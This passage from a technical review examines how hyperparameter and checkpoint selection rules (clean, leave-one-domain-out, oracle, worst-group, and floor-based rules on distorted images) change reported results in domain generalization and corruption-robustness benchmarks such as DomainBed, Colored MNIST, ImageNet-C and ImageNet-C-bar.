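| Average | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Clean selection came within 1.5 points of oracle selection on five of the seven data sets, and on Office-Home it did slightly better. The gap was larger on Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and Terra Incognita (5.5 points).

The next table compares all nine methods by their average over the seven data sets.

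| Method | Main idea | Clean selection (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimize the average loss | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | Find features with the same best classifier in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | Give more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | Blend images from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
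| MLDG | Learn how to generalize from some training domains to others | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | Match the mean and covariance of features across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Match the distributions of features across domains | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | Match them with an adversarial network | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | Do the same within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

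No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. With clean selection, ordinary training exceeded the best published results on four data sets, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than much of the earlier work. They also found that some earlier papers did not describe how the researchers chose hyperparameters, so some published scores may have come from tuning on test data.

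The order of the methods depends on the selection rule. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) ranks eighth of nine under clean selection and second under oracle selection. This jump comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Averaged over the other six data sets, IRM trails ordinary training by 1.1 points under clean selection and 1.8 points under oracle selection.

### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

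Colored MNIST is an artificial data set of handwritten digits in which color is a misleading clue. The task is to tell digits below 5 from those 5 and above. Its makers flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a network that judges only by shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then gave each image one of two colors. Color agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third, the reversed domain.

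The hardest test is on the reversed domain, after training on the other two. Color agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled training images, which makes it a better predictor than shape. In the reversed domain, a network that classifies by color is right only 10% of the time.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training domains, so it favors color. IRM is meant to prevent this by comparing the domains. It divides the network into a part $\phi$ that computes features and a classifier $w$ that turns them into predictions, and looks for

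$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } L_e(\,\cdot \circ \phi) \text{ in every training domain } e,$$

where $L_e$ is the loss in domain $e$. Color fails this condition. A classifier that sees only color should be 90% confident in one domain and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is the best for both. Shape satisfies it, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. In practice, IRM adds a penalty for violating the condition. The weight of this penalty is a hyperparameter, and DomainBed's random settings ranged from 0.1 to 100,000.

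The table compares the two methods when each domain in turn is the test domain.

| Test domain (color agrees with label) | Ordinary, clean selection (%) | IRM, clean selection (%) | Ordinary, oracle selection (%) | IRM, oracle selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% (reversed) | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

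IRM appears useless under clean selection, but under oracle selection it is on average 11.7 points better than ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The whole difference comes from testing on the reversed domain. When either of the other domains is the test domain, the training data includes the reversed domain and the conflicting colors roughly cancel out, so even ordinary training learns shape.

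If the oracle scores represent the best available candidates, clean selection lowered IRM's score by 18.4 points and ordinary training's by 6.5. The 11.9-point difference exceeded IRM's 11.7-point lead under oracle selection and reversed the ranking, as happened with methods A and B in the invented comparison.

Clean selection rejects the successful IRM networks because they have lower clean accuracy. Hemati and colleagues ran IRM and ordinary training on this task with settings from an earlier grid search for IRM, in which the penalty weight jumps from 1 to about 91,257 at step 190 of 501. IRM classified 71.0% of the training images and 65.6% of the reversed ones correctly, compared with 86.4% and 14.0% for ordinary training. A developer comparing these networks on clean validation images would almost certainly see a similar gap of about 15 points and discard the one that works in the reversed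 domain. IRM with a weak penalty is close to ordinary training, so clean selection probably chose settings with a weak penalty.

IRM can therefore help on Colored MNIST, but a developer who tuned it on clean data would not get that benefit. The oracle result also has limited practical value, since a developer with labelled images from the reversed domain could train on them instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model, and they ask researchers to label oracle results as such.

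### When a held-out shift is a worse guide than clean data

Clean selection gave a higher average accuracy than leave-one-domain-out selection for all nine methods, even though leave-one-domain-out selection measures accuracy under a shift and so seems better suited to finding robust networks. For ordinary training, the averages were 67.0% with clean selection and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out selection.

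Most of this advantage comes from one artificial data set, Colored MNIST. It accounts for 17.8 of the 22.4 points that the differences for ordinary training add up to over the seven data sets. On the other six, clean selection was ahead by 0.8 points on average and never behind. That lead is modest, but leave-one-domain-out selection takes several times as much computing, so clean selection was still the better choice on these data sets.

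To trace the failure on Colored MNIST, suppose the test domain is the one with 90% agreement. The training domains are then the one with 80% agreement and the reversed one, so leaving one out means training on a single domain. A network that learns color in the 80% domain classifies 10% of the reversed images correctly. A network that learns the opposite rule in the reversed domain classifies 20% of the images in the 80% domain correctly. The average is 15%, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50% by guessing. The selection rule may therefore select settings with which the network hardly learns, which would explain why ordinary training scored only 46.0% on this test domain, compared with 72.7% under clean selection. IRM did little better (49.3%) because it works by comparing training domains, and only one is left.

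The rule fails in the opposite way when the reversed domain is the test domain. The held-out shift is then between 90% and 80% agreement, and color still predicts the label well in both domains. Both methods scored 10.0%, no better than under clean selection.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* provides a second counterexample. It tested whether networks could recognize new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. Selection on clean data did better than selection on one held-out combination. The margin was only 0.71 points on average, but if selecting on any shifted data were better than selecting on clean data, the held-out combination should have done clearly better.

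The paper does not explain the result. A likely reason is that performance on one combination is a poor guide to performance on the others. A network may recognize small cubes without having trained on any and still fail on large spheres. The same explanation fits Colored MNIST, where the shift between the training domains was unlike the shift to the test domain. Shifted validation data helps only if its shift resembles the one in the test data. This also applies to validation on noisy images, as with Patch Gaussian, or on data from a later period.

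### Removing the misleading clue from the validation set

Sometimes a developer can build a suitable validation set from the training domains alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for misleading clues like color in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. They trained a network to guess which domain an image came from, given the image and its class label. On Colored MNIST, the domains differ only in how color relates to the label, so the network has to represent color. For every validation image, they found the image with a different label whose representation in this network was most similar, and added both to a new validation set. A red image with one label gets a red partner with the other label, so color no longer predicts the label.

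The table shows the results of changing only the validation set, and of also balancing the training data in the same way. The VREx method encourages equal losses in all training domains. The scores are averages over the three test domains.

| Method | Clean validation (%) | Balanced validation (%) | Balanced validation and training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5 | 58.2 | 71.2 |
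| IRM | 52.0 | 61.4 | 69.5 |
| VREx | 51.8 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| C-DANN | 51.7 | 63.8 | 69.1 |

The five methods are within half a point of each other with clean validation, but they span almost 7 points with balanced validation, and ordinary training comes last. In the reversed domain, balanced validation raised IRM's accuracy from 10.2% to 40.1% and ordinary training's from 10.0% to 30.7%, while accuracy in the other two domains barely fell. Ordinary training now matches its DomainBed oracle score without using any test data, but IRM is still far below its oracle score of 65.2%.

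Once the training data are also balanced, ordinary training ranks first. The special methods had an advantage only while color was a useful clue in training, so their ranking depends on both the selection rule and how the researcher prepares the data.

Balanced validation also helped on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect beards and hats were the misleading clue. Scores rose from 52.0% to 59.1% for ordinary training and from 52.1% to 61.5% for IRM. However, the procedure relies on differences between the training domains. If color agreed with the label equally often in both, training the network to predict the domain would not encourage it to represent color, and the procedure would not match the pairs by color.

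### Selecting for the worst group

Developers who know which clue is misleading can label it. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) studied data sets in which each example has a class and an attribute, and each combination of the two forms a group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the class is whether the person has blond hair and the attribute is male or female. The usual measure of robustness is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

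Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a small group. CelebA has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. If the validation set has the same proportions, a network that misclassifies every blond man loses less than one percentage point of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on two image and two text data sets. They tried 50 random settings for each method and data set, ran each setting five times, and chose the setting and epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy instead. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy under each rule, averaged over the four data sets.

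| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group (%) | Chosen by average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT: train twice, repeating the first network's mistakes | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| SUBY: discard examples until classes are equal in size | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| RWY: sample classes equally often | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| RWG: sample groups equally often | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
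| SUBG: discard examples until groups are equal in size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| gDRO: give more weight to groups with higher loss | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Selecting models by average accuracy lowered scores by 10.4 to 24.4 points and changed the ranking. The best method was gDRO under worst-group selection but SUBG under average-accuracy selection. JTT went from slightly better than ordinary training to 3.5 points worse.

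SUBG lost the least, perhaps because its accuracy stays stable during long training runs, so a poor choice of epoch does less harm. RWG balances the same groups without discarding data and lost 17.2 points. In a simulated example, RWG did well on the worst group only if the researchers stopped training at the right time, and they would be unlikely to find that time from average accuracy.

Worst-group selection requires a group label for every validation example. This weakens a common selling point of methods such as JTT, which need no group labels for training but still need them for selection. Group labels are also more valuable in the validation set than in the training set. The best method reached 76.2% (RWY) with labels only in the validation set, compared with 68.4% (SUBG) with labels only in the training set. A developer with a limited labelling budget should therefore start with the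 validation set, which is also usually much smaller. But labels help only if the developer has identified the right attribute, since a network chosen for its accuracy on blond men could still fail on people with glasses.

### Oracle selection as a leak of test data

Knowledge of the test domain can affect results even when a paper reports only clean selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that DomainBed lets researchers narrow the range of hyperparameters to save computing time. A researcher who knows from earlier experiments which settings do well in the test domain can restrict the search to those. The researcher then uses clean validation data to choose among 20 settings, all drawn from a range that was set using test results.

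Yu and colleagues measured the potential leak as accuracy under oracle selection minus accuracy under clean selection. They tested on three domains at a time, using DomainNet and NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by context, such as grass or water. When the oracle chose a separate setting for each test domain, the leak ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points.

Their remedy is to test each trained network on several domains, so that one setting has to serve them all. If $A_j(\lambda)$ is the accuracy in test domain $j$ with setting $\lambda$, then for $K$ test domains

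$$\max_\lambda \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j(\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max_\lambda A_j(\lambda).$$

The left side is what an oracle can achieve with one setting for all domains, and the right side is what it can achieve with a separate setting for each. With three domains per network, the largest leak fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points, and another fell from 0.49 to 0.10. The remedy limits but does not eliminate what a researcher can gain from knowing the test data.

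These figures are also estimates of the selection loss from clean selection, and they are small. Selecting on test data would raise accuracy by about one point at most on ordinary photographs and drawings, but by 18 points for IRM on Colored MNIST.

### The rule in recent benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks rely mainly on clean selection, for different reasons. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* uses it because the alternatives it tested did no better, but notes that a gap of almost 10 points remains, so a better rule could improve results substantially.

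*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares 16 methods for recognizing human activities from sensor data, testing them on new people, sensor positions, data sets and time periods. It uses clean selection because most studies in the field do and because real developers have no labelled data from the test domain. It also reports oracle results as an upper limit.

Oracle selection raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, about as much as in DomainBed. This may be an overestimate, since Lu and colleagues did not set aside separate test-domain data for the selection. The ranking of the methods changed little, though ordinary training moved from 11th to 8th place. The type of network affected the ranking more. ERM++, an improved form of ordinary training, ranked first under both selection rules with a convolutional network but fell to 14th with a transformer.

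## Patch Gaussian: choosing settings on noisy images with a floor on clean accuracy

In the DomainBed experiments, shifted validation data helped only when the shift resembled the one in the test data. Images from a future hospital or camera may be impossible to get in advance, but noisy validation images are easy to make by adding noise to photographs. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on noisy images, among those that met a minimum accuracy on clean images.

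### Cutout, Gaussian noise and Patch Gaussian

Lopes and colleagues compared three forms of data augmentation. Cutout replaces a randomly placed square of each training image with the average color of the data set. Gaussian augmentation draws a noise strength $\sigma$ between 0 and some maximum for each image, then adds independent noise of that strength to every pixel. In their experiments, Cutout raised clean accuracy but not robustness to noise, while Gaussian augmentation did the opposite.

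Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. Its settings are the width of the square and the maximum noise strength. A square that covers the whole image gives ordinary Gaussian augmentation, and very strong noise hides everything in the square, much as Cutout does. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the chosen settings were a width of 25 pixels and a maximum strength of 1.0. For noise over the whole image, the chosen maximum was 0.1. Patch Gaussian can use much stronger noise because part of each image usually stays clean.

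### Mean corruption error

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced along with the benchmark. Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the error of network $f$ on distortion type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for that type is

$$CE_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{reference})},$$

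and mCE is its average over the 15 types. The original reference is AlexNet, an early image classifier. If a network's errors on foggy images are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60% and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the corruption error for fog is 175/350 = 0.5. Dividing by the reference keeps the hardest distortions from dominating the average.

A lower mCE is better. Like shifted accuracy, mCE usually improves as clean accuracy rises, but not always. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, while DenseNet-121 had a clean error of 25.6% and an mCE of 73.4%. Choosing between them on clean accuracy would select ResNet-50, which has the worse mCE.

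### The selection rule

Lopes and colleagues measured robustness with Gaussian noise at six strengths. For candidate $c$, let $A_\sigma(c)$ be its accuracy on images with noise of strength $\sigma$. Their score is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\sigma} A_\sigma(c) - A_{\text{clean}}(c), \qquad \sigma \in \{0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 1.0\}.$$

Among the candidates with a clean accuracy of at least $Z$, they chose the one with the highest $R$. If none reached $Z$, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy, unless they stated otherwise.

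Lopes and colleagues selected settings using noise instead of the benchmark's full set of distortions to avoid overfitting the benchmark. They expected this to help with other distortions too, because earlier work had found that accuracy on noisy images correlates with mCE. But the selection data still overlaps with the benchmark, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 distortion types, and two others, shot noise and impulse noise, are similar. Lopes and colleagues therefore also reported mCE without these three.

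Because $R$ subtracts clean accuracy, it can favor a network that is worse on clean images and no better on noisy ones. Suppose that two networks both average 60% on noisy images, with clean accuracies of 97.0% and 96.5%. Their scores are −37.0 and −36.5, so the second network ranks higher. With a floor on clean accuracy, plain accuracy on the noisy images would be a better score.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the floor on clean accuracy was 96.5%, but the published network with Gaussian augmentation had 94.1%. Lopes and colleagues must therefore have applied the fallback clause, choosing the Gaussian setting by clean accuracy and the Patch Gaussian setting by robustness to noise. The same happened with two of the other three networks. This difference in selection favors Patch Gaussian, though probably not by enough to explain its lead. For ResNet-200 on ImageNet, Lopes and colleagues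 also tested a stronger Gaussian setting, which lowered mCE from 0.658 to 0.644, still above Patch Gaussian's 0.604.

Another flaw is that they measured the floor on clean test images. When a network passes partly by luck, the same lucky score becomes its final clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian cleared the 96.5% floor by 0.1 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.2 points on 10,000 test images. The resulting inflation is probably small, as it was in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. It would hardly affect the mCE results, but it could account for part of Patch Gaussian's 0.4-point gain in clean accuracy over the baseline. Measuring the floor on held-out validation images would have avoided the problem.

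### One set of networks under several rules

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the wide residual network. The baseline uses only flipped and cropped images. It is the reference for mCE here, so its mCE is 1 by definition. The selection rule gave a width of 12 pixels for Cutout, and Lopes and colleagues added the 16-pixel version for comparison with earlier papers.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE without noise types |
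|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 94.1 | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Cutout, 12 pixels | 96.8 | 1.265 | 1.185 |
| Cutout, 16 pixels | 97.0 | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6 | 0.797 | 0.858 |

If we use the test scores as validation scores, these figures can illustrate how a developer's choice depends on the selection rule. We start with the baseline, 16-pixel Cutout and Gaussian augmentation as candidates, then add Patch Gaussian.

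| Rule | Choice among the first three | Choice with Patch Gaussian added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | Cutout | Cutout |
| Lowest mCE | Gaussian | Patch Gaussian |
| Lowest mCE with at least 96% clean accuracy | Baseline | Patch Gaussian |
| Lowest mCE with at least 96.5% clean accuracy | Cutout | Patch Gaussian |

With three candidates, the rules disagree completely, and moving the floor by half a point changes the result. The 96% floor also leads to a poor decision, picking the baseline over Cutout and giving up 0.8 points of clean accuracy for an mCE advantage of 0.002, which is surely noise. A floor rule ignores differences in clean accuracy above the floor, so it needs a tie-break that favors the more accurate network when robustness scores are nearly equal.

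Every selection rule picks Patch Gaussian except clean selection, which still picks Cutout because its clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher. Adding Patch Gaussian to the candidates raises the mCE penalty for clean selection from 0.115 to 0.205.

When the three noise types are excluded (last column of the first table), Cutout has both the lowest mCE and the highest clean accuracy of the first three candidates, so selecting on clean accuracy doesn't sacrifice robustness until Patch Gaussian is added. The noise types account for nearly all of Gaussian augmentation's advantage over the baseline, but only about 44% of Patch Gaussian's. Patch Gaussian therefore also helps with distortions other than noise, at least within this benchmark.

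The 12-pixel Cutout network suggests that the score $R$ can be misleading. The rule selected this network for its robustness to noise, but its mCE is far worse than that of the 16-pixel version, and the two mCE columns imply that it is also worse on the noise types. If 16 pixels was among the candidates, the noise strengths used for selection may explain the choice. Networks that never trained on noise may do little better than chance at most of these strengths, in which case a high $R$ mainly reflects low clean accuracy.

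### Images and distortions for a validation set

The images for a distorted validation set should come from the same source as the training data but not be used for training or testing. For CIFAR-10, a developer could hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, the developer should also hold out training images, because most researchers use the official validation images for testing. Measuring clean and distorted accuracy on the same held-out images makes the comparison between them more precise.

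With four distortion types at five severities, 5,000 images become 100,000. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, testing a network on all of them takes about three-quarters as much computation as an epoch of training on the other 45,000 images. Doing this once at the end of a 200-epoch run adds little, but doing it after every epoch increases the run's computation by about three-quarters. To choose checkpoints, the developer can instead apply one randomly chosen type and severity to each image and reuse the same distorted images every time. Each test then takes about 4% as much computation as a training epoch. Adding distorted copies of the same photographs is not a substitute for adding new photographs.

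Severities should cover the range expected in use. A distortion cannot help choose between candidates if it is so mild that they all do as well as on clean images, or so strong that they all guess. File format also matters, because the published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files and the compression alters the other distortions. For ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian's mCE was 5% below the baseline's on the published files and 13% below it on a version with 12 of the distortion types and no extra compression.

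Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that fitting the benchmark's own distortion types would make researchers overestimate robustness, so they supplied four extra types for validation, one for each category of distortion. These are speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels; Gaussian blur, which averages neighboring pixels; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens; and saturation, which makes colors stronger or weaker. Lopes and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead, and neither of the two more recent methods described below used the extra types to choose settings.

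### A rule fixed in advance

A developer who picks a floor after seeing the results can justify almost any candidate, as the CIFAR-10 example shows, so the rule has to be set before looking at them. A floor suits a developer who has a firm requirement for accuracy on clean images, or who will accept some fixed loss of that accuracy relative to ordinary training.

Floors on clean accuracy vary widely in published work. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, required a model to keep at least 90% of the clean accuracy of a network without their method and to have higher accuracy on distorted images. If the ordinary network scores 95%, this allows a drop to 85.5%. Lopes and colleagues set their floor at 96.5%, which was above their baseline's accuracy.

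Lopes and colleagues also show how much the floor can affect a comparison. With a floor of 76.0%, the Patch Gaussian ResNet-50 they selected on ImageNet had an mCE of 0.714. They then lowered the floor to 74.6%, the clean accuracy of a rival network trained on photographs repainted in other styles. The network selected with this floor had a clean accuracy of 75.6% and an mCE of 0.693, the same mCE as the rival's. When the noise corruptions were excluded from the mCE, the rival still did better, with 0.699 against 0.718. Using the rival's clean accuracy as the floor is a fair way to compare two methods if the paper reports doing so, as this one does.

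A weighted sum is more suitable when the developer can estimate how often distorted inputs will occur. If a share $w$ of inputs will be distorted, expected accuracy is

$$(1-w)\,A_{\text{clean}} + w\,A_{\text{dist}},$$

where $A_{\text{dist}}$ is the accuracy on distorted inputs. In the invented comparison at the start, method A's checkpoints had clean and distorted accuracies of 90 and 70%, 91 and 66%, and 91.5 and 60%. The third is best if fewer than about 8% of inputs are distorted, the second is best between 8 and 20%, and the first is best above 20%. Clean selection is the special case in which $w$ is zero.

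A weighted score and a floor on clean accuracy can select different models, even when the developer can adjust both the weight and the floor. If we score the first three CIFAR-10 candidates by clean accuracy minus some multiple of mCE, Cutout scores highest for small multiples and Gaussian augmentation for large ones. The baseline doesn't score highest for any multiple, although a 96% floor selects it.

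A researcher who doesn't know what users will need can publish the whole trade-off curve, which contains every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on both scores. The first three candidates are all on this curve. Adding Patch Gaussian removes the baseline and Gaussian augmentation from it, because Patch Gaussian is better than both on clean and distorted images. Its advantage over those two networks therefore holds for any floor or weight, but its advantage over Cutout depends on how much the user values robustness.

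### When validation distortions resemble the test

The main objection to a distorted validation set is that it can inflate claims of robustness. A setting chosen for its accuracy on speckle noise will probably do well on Gaussian noise too, but a paper that reports this as robustness to distortions in general would overstate its result.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) offers a way to measure how similar two distortions are. They overlap when networks that are robust to one also tend to be robust to the other. A researcher could test a varied set of networks on every distortion, then use strongly overlapping types either all for selection or all for testing.

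The formula for choosing among seeds gives a rough estimate of the inflation. If a researcher picks the best of $k$ settings on the selection types, the expected gain over an average setting on the test types is $r\,m_k\,\sigma$, where $r$ is the correlation between accuracy on the two sets of types, $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of test accuracy across settings, and $m_k$ is again the expected best of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 settings and a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain is 3.4 points for a correlation of 0.9 but only 1.1 points for a correlation of 0.3. A test on closely related distortions would show about three times the benefit users could expect on less similar ones.

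Training creates the same problem, and there the evidence is stronger. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar augmentations are to test distortions. They passed altered images through a network with ordinary training and recorded how much each alteration $t$ changed the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. Writing $f(t)$ for this average change, they defined the distance between an augmentation method and a distortion as

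$$d = \min_{a} \left\| f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\|,$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average of $f$ over samples of the distortion.

In one study, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 test distortions, the rank correlation between the error and the distance from the augmentations to the distortion was above 0.6, so augmentations more similar to a distortion tended to give lower error on it. Some similarities are easy to miss. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur without having been trained on it. Removing the exact test distortions from training therefore does not ensure that the remaining augmentations are dissimilar to them.

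The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average because rare examples can be enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

They then built ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of ten distortion types chosen from 30 new ones because they were unlike those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the two benchmarks would be about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. The table gives the average error of ResNet-50 on each benchmark.

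| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of image operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (random combinations of simple operations) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (images altered by a second network) | 41.0 | 48.3 |

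Patch Gaussian reduced error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar distortions. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but was 4.2 points worse on the dissimilar distortions, where it also did worse than AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10 it kept a larger share of its improvement, 3.3 of 10 points. The earlier finding that Patch Gaussian helps with distortions other than noise therefore holds for the types in ImageNet-C but is weak evidence that it helps with others.

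Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation for robustness and found no consistent rise in error, so the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, is not simply harder. However, its results also depend on its particular distortions. Without two of the ten types, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have had errors of 57.2% and 57.3%, almost the same as ordinary training's 57.4%.

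These results do not show how much of Patch Gaussian's loss came from selection, because the method is both trained and tuned on noise. Training on similar distortions is probably the larger cause, since training can adjust millions of weights, while selection only chooses among a few finished networks.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating distortions like any other data, with separate types for training, validation and testing. They think the four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the 15 test types to work well for this. A researcher could instead select on ImageNet-C and test on ImageNet-C-bar. But a validation shift that differs from the test shift may be no better than clean data, as in DomainBed.

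The types of distortion to use for selection therefore depend on the claim. If a company knows what kinds of blur and compression its cameras produce, it can select a model on those distortions, run the final test on separate images, and claim robustness to those kinds. To claim robustness to unfamiliar distortions, it must test the model on types not used in training or selection.

### Tuning and testing on the same shifted data

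Lee and Kang measured this inflation in a related task, out-of-distribution detection. These detectors use a trained classifier's internal features to recognize images unlike its training data, usually images of other classes. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so random guessing scores 50%.

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted each detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same half of the images from one unfamiliar data set. The first version was fitted on the other half of that data set, and the second on images from the other unfamiliar data sets. Neither was fitted on any test images, so the difference in results comes from knowing the data set, not from memorizing images. The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The constant in its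 second row comes from a separate data set that the benchmark reserves for validation.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same data set (%) | ImageNet, new data set (%) | CIFAR-100, same data set (%) | CIFAR-100, new data set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the reserved validation data set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
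| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Choosing one constant on the reserved data set caused no inflation. Choosing it on the data set used for testing inflated the score by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Fitting weights to all the classifier's features inflated the score by 7.26 and 19.82 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the detector that seemed best was the worst on new data.

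For a linear detector, the inflation has a simple form. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift in average features from familiar images to unfamiliar data set $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other data sets. The difference between the two ways of fitting, in standard deviations of the detector's output, is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

The predicted inflation is zero when the new data set differs from familiar images in the same direction as the others. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation on the ImageNet classifiers. The inflation did not depend only on the number of fitted weights. On ImageNet, detectors with 13 weights had an inflation of 1.94 points when they used the summary measures and 10.92 points when they used 13 random combinations of features. These random combinations can reveal which class an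 image resembles.

Selecting a training setting is most like choosing one constant, so these results suggest that a distorted validation set causes little inflation if its distortion types differ from those in the test. The benefit may also be small, because the constant chosen on the reserved data set did hardly better than no tuning. The larger fits are more like training on distortions that resemble the test, where Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage. But recognizing unfamiliar images is a different task from classifying distorted ones, and the effects may differ in size.

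### Selection in recent work on distortions

Attias and colleagues used the floor on clean accuracy to choose two settings for a method that makes a network's features reflect the pixel-by-pixel similarity of images. They tested candidate settings against several kinds of noise and attack, found that the trends usually agreed, and suggested Gaussian noise as a quick first screen. The method also improved accuracy on standard distortions such as blur. It gave no protection against SimBA, an attack that changes an image step by step using only the network's outputs, and a screen based on noise would not have revealed this weakness.

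Other papers state no rule for choosing settings. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) improve robustness by keeping the early filters whose responses change least when an image is distorted, and replacing the rest with rearranged copies of the ones they keep. They describe their benchmarks as "used exclusively for testing", but they also compare design choices by accuracy on ImageNet-C. For example, they used ResNet-18 to test different ways of measuring the similarity between responses to clean and distorted images.

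| Similarity measure | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 69.2 | 32.9 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 67.4 | 36.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 67.3 | 36.4 |
| SVCCA (compares the main patterns of response) | 69.6 | 33.2 |
| CKA (compares similarities between images) | 68.6 | 34.8 |

Yang and colleagues chose CKA as the best balance. Selecting on clean accuracy would have led to SVCCA, and selecting on ImageNet-C alone would have led to the sum of absolute differences. A clean accuracy floor of 68% gives CKA, while a floor at the accuracy of ordinary training gives SVCCA. The differences may be partly luck, since accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% when they repeated their method with eight seeds.

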